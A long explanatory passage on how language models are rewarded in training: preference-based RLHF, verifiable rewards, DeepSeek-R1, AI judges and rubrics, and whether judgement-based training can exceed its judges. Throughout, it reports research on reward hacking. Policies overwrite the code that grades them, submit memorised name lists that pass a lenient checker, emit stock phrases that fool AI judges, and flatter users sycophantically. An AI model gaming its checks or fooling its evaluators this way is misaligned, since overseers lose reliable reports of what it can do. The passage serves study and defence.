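Developers can learn several rewards instead of one for everybody. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, sorts evaluators into groups by their choices, fits a reward to each group, and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In their experiments, this improved the win rate for minority groups by more than 33% without worsening results for the majority.

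The method requires comparing rewards across groups, but preference data don't provide a common scale for doing so. Each group's reward is determined only up to an additive constant, and its scale depends on how consistently the group's members answer, so a group that answers carelessly will appear to have weaker preferences. The smallest groups also supply the least data.

A separate reward for each user would avoid the need for compromise, since a chatbot can give short answers to one user and long answers to another. But adapting to users can also make a model more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user directly before a question designed to invite unwarranted agreement, such agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a user who revealed a personality and opinions also increased it, even when someone else asked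 the question. A long analytical text with no personal content reduced it slightly.

That experiment changed only what the models read and did not train them on individual rewards. Training on one person's ratings could make the problem worse, because the user who holds the mistaken belief would also be the judge. A user's own preference is the right standard for how long an answer should be, but not for whether a medicine is safe to stop taking, and a thumbs-up does not show which of the two the user was judging.

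## Automatic checks, rubrics and AI judges as rewards

*Verifiable rewards* for maths and code brought programmed scoring back to tasks outside games. A program checks a maths answer against the answer key or runs code through its tests, and the result is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe. It finds that most open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, now depend on such rewards.

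### One training step on a maths problem

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. With GRPO, the usual algorithm, a training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the problem, say 16, each with its own working.
2. A program finds the final result in each answer and compares it with 5,050. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

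$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

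The advantage applies to every token in an answer, so training also reinforces any faulty step in a correct answer. As in the thermostat example, this misplaced credit averages out only if faulty steps usually lead to worse results.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. The company trained the first of the paper's two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a language model that had learned only to predict text, without first training it to imitate good answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the working between set markers.

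DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. Human evaluators would have been far too slow. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, and scoring them at a minute each would have taken a person about 89,000 hours.

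The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it went back over its own work. Reinforcement learning built on abilities the starting model already had from its training text, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some answers written by other AI models.

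People still set the standard by writing the problems and answer keys. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. For programming contests with secret tests, it had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. It then checked the tests against people's past contest entries and kept those that correct entries passed and that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

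R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its working and was weak at writing and general questions. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek began by training the model to imitate several thousand examples in a more readable style. It added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the working easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to general requests. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner.

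The last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used the learned preference rewards only in the final 400. With more steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
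| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage combined both kinds of reward, so the table does not show the effect of each, but the large gains were on the two tests of general requests. GPT-4 judged both tests, and it could favour a model trained on another AI's preferences. People seem to have agreed with its judgement, though, since R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking of users' votes in January 2025.

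DeepSeek has since replaced its reward models for general requests. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), programs still check the tasks that are easy to verify, but the policy itself scores answers to the rest against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek reports that this works better than the old approach and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, then trains a single model on the specialists' predictions.

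### When the checker is wrong

A verifiable reward can be wrong, although Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that describes it as practically immune to hacking, since a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The rules of Go define winning, but a maths checker only compares an answer with a key, and it may not recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. Four configurations of popular maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct rewritten answers. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer in maths, but they reject about 7–14% of correct ones and 42–65% of correct answers to general science questions.

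Software tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. An automated search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of real programming problems. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the given statement, which may not express the problem the mathematician intended.

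How much harm these errors do depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so training should still improve the model, though more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which made $J$ 0.2. The model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed with 30% reversed, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will work.

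Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. If a checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, a wrong answer with that word gets the same advantage as a correct one. On a hard problem where no answer in the group is correct, that wrong answer may be the only one with a positive advantage. When researchers built a checker that accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. The model did not exploit a pattern that worked only half the time, because doing so gained it too little.

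*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Hacking increased as more problems shared it, and the effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. A wrong answer that is accepted on one problem is therefore most dangerous when the policy can reuse it on others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that the direction of the error also matters. For a given amount of error in choosing between answers, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with checkers that were too lenient as with those that were too strict.

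### Training runs that exploited a check

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest controlled case. The task was to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed.

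Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in the checker. The copy trained with the lenient checker increasingly submitted lists of train names instead of rules. The other copy's checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a real rule still worked but a list of names failed, and this copy did not learn the shortcut. Among finished models, GPT-5-mini used the shortcut more often as its reasoning effort increased, with 0 uses at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Several older models without this kind of training never used it, but they differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways, so the comparison between the two copies is better evidence of the cause. Both tests covered only this family of logic puzzles.

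A policy with access to the checker can also change it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat.

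Weak tests do not always lead to this. With one set of programming tests that let some wrong programs pass, the reward rose about 8 points more than the model's real progress justified, but accuracy on new problems did not suffer. The share of wrong programs that passed also stayed about the same over 800 training steps, presumably because the policy found no general way to exploit the tests.

Developers can look for such faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding a checker large numbers of unusual inputs to find wrong answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that a stricter set of graders for AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. For some checks, developers have had to bring back a learned judge, because a program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs but not that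 they answer the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier projects that added a reward model or an AI judge for this purpose and needed extra memory and computing as a result.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct final answer does not show that the working was sound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained only on final answers. Human reviewers found six kinds of faulty reasoning behind its correct results, including rules generalised from a few cases and errors that happened to cancel out. In a *miracle step*, the correct result appears without justification after working that does not lead to it.

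The model may take many of these steps because it remembers the answer. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely responses. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. A reward for the final answer encourages the model to recall a result as much as to derive one.

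Larger models also sometimes reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 problems that the small model had solved only in this way. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. The problems were chosen to expose this fault, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems, and newer models may do better.

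As a remedy, Mang and colleagues had a language model score the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of AIME problems solved with sound reasoning at least once in up to 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Test scores can also rise when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards improved one maths model's score on a popular test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The gain mostly did not appear in other model families, and researchers still disagree about whether it came from the training algorithm, test problems in the model's original training text, or something else. A higher score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a reward taught the model to reason.

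### AI judges in place of human comparisons

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which used a language model instead of people to judge which answers were less harmful. The company wrote a list of principles about avoiding harm, and the model used them to choose between pairs of answers. A reward model then learned from those choices in the usual way. People still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic reported that crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm.

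This method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward is a later example. Human judgement enters through the written instructions and, indirectly, through whatever people contributed to the judge's training. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that this method optimises the policy for one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

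A *generative reward model* gives its verdict in text, often after explaining its reasons, as some vision-language reward models for robots do. It can read a reference answer and allow for different wording, so it avoids some mistakes that a rigid rule would make. But it tends to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of maths problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

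Some of these errors are easy to trigger. When the answer was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found phrases it accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

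AI judges, like reward models, also share errors, so combining several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi also describe policies that learned to fool both the judge that supplied the reward and the stronger judge used for evaluation. A high score from a second AI judge therefore does not show that people would approve.

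### Rubrics

A *rubric* breaks the overall judgement into separate written criteria with weights. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the result. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, $g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and faults have negative weights $w_k$:

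$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: advising the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), listing the warning signs (weight 3) and recommending a home remedy (weight −2). An answer that advises calling an ambulance, omits the warning signs and recommends no remedy scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

People may write the criteria themselves, as physicians did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, or have a model write them. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model reads seven ranked answers to each request and writes three to five criteria, which stay fixed during training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics, and another model applies them. Whoever writes a rubric for a particular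 question needs to know the answer. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, rubrics written without a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, while rubrics written with one led to 35.9.

The best AI judges apply criteria about as consistently as people do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement, within the range found between human graders. The researchers then used these three models as a panel to check what happened when policies were trained on other judges' verdicts.

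One training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training. During training, its scores rose much faster than the panel's. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly gained credits early on and 65% by the end. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

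Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus biases plus random noise, and hacking as a policy learning to exploit the biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for hacking during training by having a stronger judge from another model family score the policy every 20 steps. A widening gap between this judge's scores and the training judge's suggests hacking, while a constant gap only reflects a fixed bias.

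Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises while the policy is still learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it.

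A better judge cannot make up for qualities the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged the answers as a whole preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers had more chances to score.

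*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medical consultations. Without a rubric, one AI judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and another did in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so the problem depends on the field and the criteria. These results show that rubric scores and AI judges' overall impressions can diverge, but human readers would have to confirm which is right.

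### Five kinds of reward compared

The table compares these rewards with those from games and RLHF. "Shaped score" includes hand-weighted rewards like those for Dota, and "cost" means the cost of scoring one more answer or game.

| Reward | Who sets the standard | What computes it | Cost per query | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win signal | The rules of the game | The game's code | Almost nothing once the game is over | Wins are too rare for an untrained policy to learn from |
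| Shaped score | Game designers, or developers who choose the weights | The game's code | Almost nothing | The policy collects points at the expense of the goal |
| Verifiable check | Whoever writes the answer key or the tests | A program that compares results or runs code | Usually little, though long software tests take time | Unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, or faulty code passes the tests |
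| Rubric with AI judge | Whoever writes the criteria, whether a person or a model | A language model, with a program to add up the weights | At least one call to a language model | The judge credits half-met criteria, and the rubric omits something important |
| Model of human comparisons | Evaluators, through their choices | A neural network trained on those choices | One pass through the network, after people have supplied the comparisons | The model overrates behaviour nobody judged and repeats evaluators' biases |

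## Can training on human judgement produce more skill than the judges have?

The winner in Go depends only on the rules, not on what experts think of the moves, so AlphaGo Zero could learn strategies that no person would have taught it. A reward learned from people's judgement may not allow this. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that RLHF cannot do for language models what self-play did for Go.

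### AlphaGo trained on votes

Karpathy asks what would have happened if AlphaGo's developers had trained it like a chatbot. People would look at two board positions and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 votes, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning would train the program to reach positions with a high predicted reward. He expects that this would have led nowhere interesting:

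1. The reward model imitates a quick human impression, which he calls a "vibe check".
2. That impression is not the goal, because people may like positions that lose.
3. The reward model gives a few unusual positions very high scores by accident, and reinforcement learning finds them. Developers can add these positions to the training data, but the program will find others.
4. Developers therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, long before the program could discover much.

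Karpathy considers the accidental high scores a much worse problem than the misleading votes. But even if the reward model predicted every vote perfectly, the program would still be learning to reach positions that people like, however long training continued.

Even then, the program might play better than the voters, because it could look many moves further ahead before judging positions as they would. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching deeply and scoring positions with a function that people had largely designed. The same approach never produced a Go program of professional strength, partly because nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. Voters wouldn't have to write it down, so a program trained on their votes might have played better than Karpathy suggests, though probably not as well as one trained on wins.

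### Votes on finished games

The thought experiment turns out differently if people vote on finished games. They need to know the rules, but no strategy, to say which of two games the program won. Suppose they get this right 95% of the time and their mistakes are random. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a won game a reward about 2.9 higher than a lost one, since $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, however strange the winning moves were. The program would be trained to win, as AlphaGo Zero was. At ten seconds a vote, 100,000 votes would take about 280 hours.

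*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Judges who saw only the position after the move might well have marked it down, but they would have recognised the win if they had seen the finished game.

The reward model could still miscount the territory on an unusual final board, and the program could learn to produce such boards. New votes would help, as they did in the Atari experiments, because people can see that the count is wrong. Leike and colleagues call this problem, known as reward hacking, possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, but cite those experiments as a sign that developers can avoid it in practice. But new votes can't correct a mistake that the voters share, such as a dislike of Move 37.

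Voters could also consult a strong Go program before they choose between unfinished positions. Their votes would then approach the program's evaluation, and the trained player could become far better than any voter. But Go programs became strong by learning from wins. For a task without a win signal, developers would first have to find another way to train the advising program.

### When approval is the goal

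Karpathy's post lists four requests for which an objective reward is hard to find: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing a Python package, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. His claim that approval is only a stand-in for the goal is truer of some of these tasks than others. A joke's only purpose is its audience's reaction, so that audience's vote measures success almost directly. Readers can judge a summary's clarity and choice of detail, but they can't tell whether it is true if they haven't seen the article. The Java request has turned out to be the most like the game of Go, since a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

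### Recognising what one cannot produce

Karpathy himself thinks RLHF is useful, mainly because choosing is easier than writing. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several. Leike and colleagues base their research programme partly on the same assumption, that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. They note exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where an answer is about as hard to check as to produce unless it comes with an explanation that the person can examine.

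Another argument that human judges can train a system to exceed their own skill comes from complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that many problems, like the route-finding task in Razin and colleagues' experiment, are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. The analogy with human judgement works best where the standard of success is exact, which is rarely the case for a business plan or a novel.

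Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how judging can also be easier to learn than acting. A reward model needs only enough examples to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats everything else, but a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. In their tests on summarising Reddit posts, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one as large as the policy. This suggests that a good summary is simpler to recognise than to write, though GPT-4o judged the results.

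For training, the judge's own skill at the task matters less than whether the judge can tell the policy's better attempts from its worse ones. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. Both are right 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If a judge picks the right one from such a pair with probability $q$, the accuracy of the chosen answers is

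$$0.16 + 0.48\,q$$

At $q = 0.8$ this is 54%, even if the judge could have answered only 20% of the questions alone. At $q = 0.5$ it stays at 40%, and at lower values of $q$ the judge makes the policy worse. Training on judgement can therefore make a policy more skilled than its judges, but it stops helping once they can no longer tell which of its answers is better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues measure the advantage in a similar way, by comparing a model's average answer with the one a judge selects from several.

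The advantage can be small or absent. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports that language models struggle to tell their own better answers from their worse ones. The test used answers to which the model assigned high probability. This may have made them hard to tell apart, but a well-trained policy also produces answers like that.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and with more training most could do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither state nor confirm the results of thinly documented events, such as old lottery draws. They could confirm, but not state, the results of events with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for recent, well-documented events.

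Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave only the new answer when questioned, but when checking answers they still accepted the old one too. A judge with this fault would approve outdated answers. These experiments tested models' memory for facts, so they may reveal little about how people judge a proof or an essay. But they show that the advantage of judging over doing depends on what the judge and the performer have each learned, so that advantage can disappear as a policy improves.

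### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that people can be good judges of results. They object to *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that this usually caps performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

They want rewards to come from the consequences instead. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of tensile strength. People can also supply such *grounded* rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was delicious. An expert who expects the cake to be delicious after only reading the recipe has prejudged it. Karpathy's voters likewise prejudge positions, whereas voters on finished games report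 consequences.

Silver and Sutton also leave room for feedback on the choice of reward. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns signals from the world into a reward for it. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. With a weighted sum in place of the network, one could write this as

$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i s_i\Big]$$

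where the $s_i$ are signals such as heart rate and steps walked, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy $\pi_w$. A few human judgements set the weights, and the system practises on the signals without further help.

Human judgement, with its weaknesses, thus still decides what counts as success. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", which are close to the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Whether a thumbs-up is grounded depends on the task, because a reader can report that a joke made them laugh but can only guess at the consequences of medical advice they have just received. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the essay, agrees that systems which learn from experience could become very powerful, but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline,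 how to make them follow instructions or care about people's welfare.

Some consequences are also too slow or too dangerous to learn from. In a later post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that practice requires a system to be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward automatically. A materials simulator meets all three conditions, but a yearly Spanish exam doesn't, because nobody can reset a student after a bad year of lessons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million scored answers, and a tutor rewarded by one exam per student per year would need 5.3 million student-years to collect as many. Leike and colleagues add that a cooking robot might use poisonous ingredients. It has to learn not to before anyone eats the meal, so somebody has to judge the action in advance.

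### Helping people to judge

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, gives a similar defence of judging actions before their results are known. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he writes that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems safe is for people to evaluate actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He says simple versions may fail because consequences are hard to evaluate. He worked on RLHF partly because more elaborate methods would need the same techniques for learning from expensive judgements.

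One of those methods is *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed for outcomes that people can't evaluate alone, such as machine code or a new gene released into an ecosystem. Developers first train an assistant on a task that people can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, and the system trained on that task helps with the next. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Most educated people could judge the assistants' work, and the developers could use it instead of reading every draft.

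The method works only if the assistants cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is original, training may produce a well-constructed copy of an existing book. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from level to level. Suppose each level adds errors to 5% of judgements. If no level corrects the errors it inherits, up to 25% of judgements could be wrong after five levels. If each level removes half of them, the rate stays below 10% however many levels there are.

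Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered directly. Others read two answers with their working, criticised them and gave their own answer. Others criticised two of those critiques, and a last group criticised the resulting critiques. In a second experiment with harder questions, an AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, produced the answers and critiques. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics.

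| Stage | People judging people | People judging the model | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 66.3 | 43.8 | 63.3 |
| Criticising two answers | 82.5 | 68.8 | 61.7 |
| Criticising two critiques | 90.6 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| One level further | 93.8 | 65.6 | Not tested |

Part of the rise in the first column comes from pooling effort. A majority vote among seven people who answered directly, which takes about as much work as the last stage, was right 85.9% of the time. The rise from 90.6% to 93.8% is only two questions out of 64. The second column matters more for recursive reward modelling. People who could answer 43.8% of the questions alone reached 70.3% by working from the model's critiques and outperformed the model, though the extra level then made them slightly worse.

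Nobody trained a policy on these judgements, so the experiment does not show whether the critiques would stay useful once a model had learned to write answers that withstand them.

### Systems that outdid people

Several systems trained on comparisons have done better than the people they were measured against, but each case falls short of what AlphaGo Zero did. The superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro came from runs in which the synthetic oracle, rather than people, judged the comparisons. The simulated robot learned a backflip that its judges could not have performed, but they could see at once whether it had landed. Evaluators preferred some learned summaries to human-written ones, but that preference was the same kind of approval that the system had trained on. In all these cases, the judges could recognise success. None of the systems found a good strategy that its judges would have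 rejected, as Go players might have rejected Move 37.

Karpathy wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with true rewards on a language model in an open domain and at scale. By December 2025, in a review quoted by Willison (2025), he described verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training. The mathematics and programming results of 2026 followed. In October, for instance, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, a computer-checkable version was ready a day after the models found the proof.

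A proof checker can confirm a proof whatever reward the system that wrote it was trained on, so such results don't show that checkable rewards produced them. The published accounts of rewards concern other systems. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a formal proof system. DeepSeek's report describes the mix of programmed checks and written criteria used to train DeepSeek-V4. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, says that the leading laboratories train their models in huge environments with "verification rewards", but he was an outside observer and did not say which rewards produced which result.

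His account of programming fits the idea that skill grows fastest where a program can check the results. The best models could restructure 100,000 lines of code and find unknown security flaws, but the code they wrote, though it worked, was often bloated, brittle and unpleasant to read. He guessed that training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. He also thinks that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a panel of AI judges for writing. But his 2024 objections apply to such a panel too, since its verdict is an impression that a policy can learn to exploit. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification could prove harder than training the models.

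### Experiments that could settle it

Much of the disagreement is about how much easier judging is than doing, which researchers could test by running Karpathy's thought experiment. They could have Go players of known strength vote on positions from the opening, the middle of the game and finished games, then train a separate program on each set of votes. If the programs trained on early positions stopped improving near the voters' level while the others went far beyond it, that would support the view, held by Karpathy and by Silver and Sutton, that judging before the result is known is what limits skill. If all the programs far surpassed the voters, the limit would be much higher than they think. A cheaper first version could use a weak Go program instead of human players.

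A separate question is whether AI assistance keeps judges accurate as tasks get harder. To test this, researchers could use problems whose answers they know but hide from the judges and the training process. One policy would train on judgements people made alone, and another on judgements they made with AI critiques. The researchers would mainly measure how often the judges are right about each policy's newest answers, at several levels of difficulty. Recursive reward modelling would look much more promising if assisted judges stayed accurate throughout training. If their accuracy fell while their approval rose, the policy would have learned to produce wrong answers that judges accept even with the AI critiques.

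The third dispute is over which valuable tasks have consequences that can serve as a reward, and settling it would take a separate trial in each field. Researchers could train one AI language tutor on teachers' ratings of its lessons and another on what pupils remember a week later, then compare their pupils' results in an exam months afterwards. If the second tutor's pupils did clearly better, that would show that the teachers had undervalued some good lessons. If both groups did equally well, developers could use the ratings and avoid the week's wait. Researchers would also have to ask pupils whether they still wanted to learn the language, because a tutor can raise test scores in ways that put people off it.
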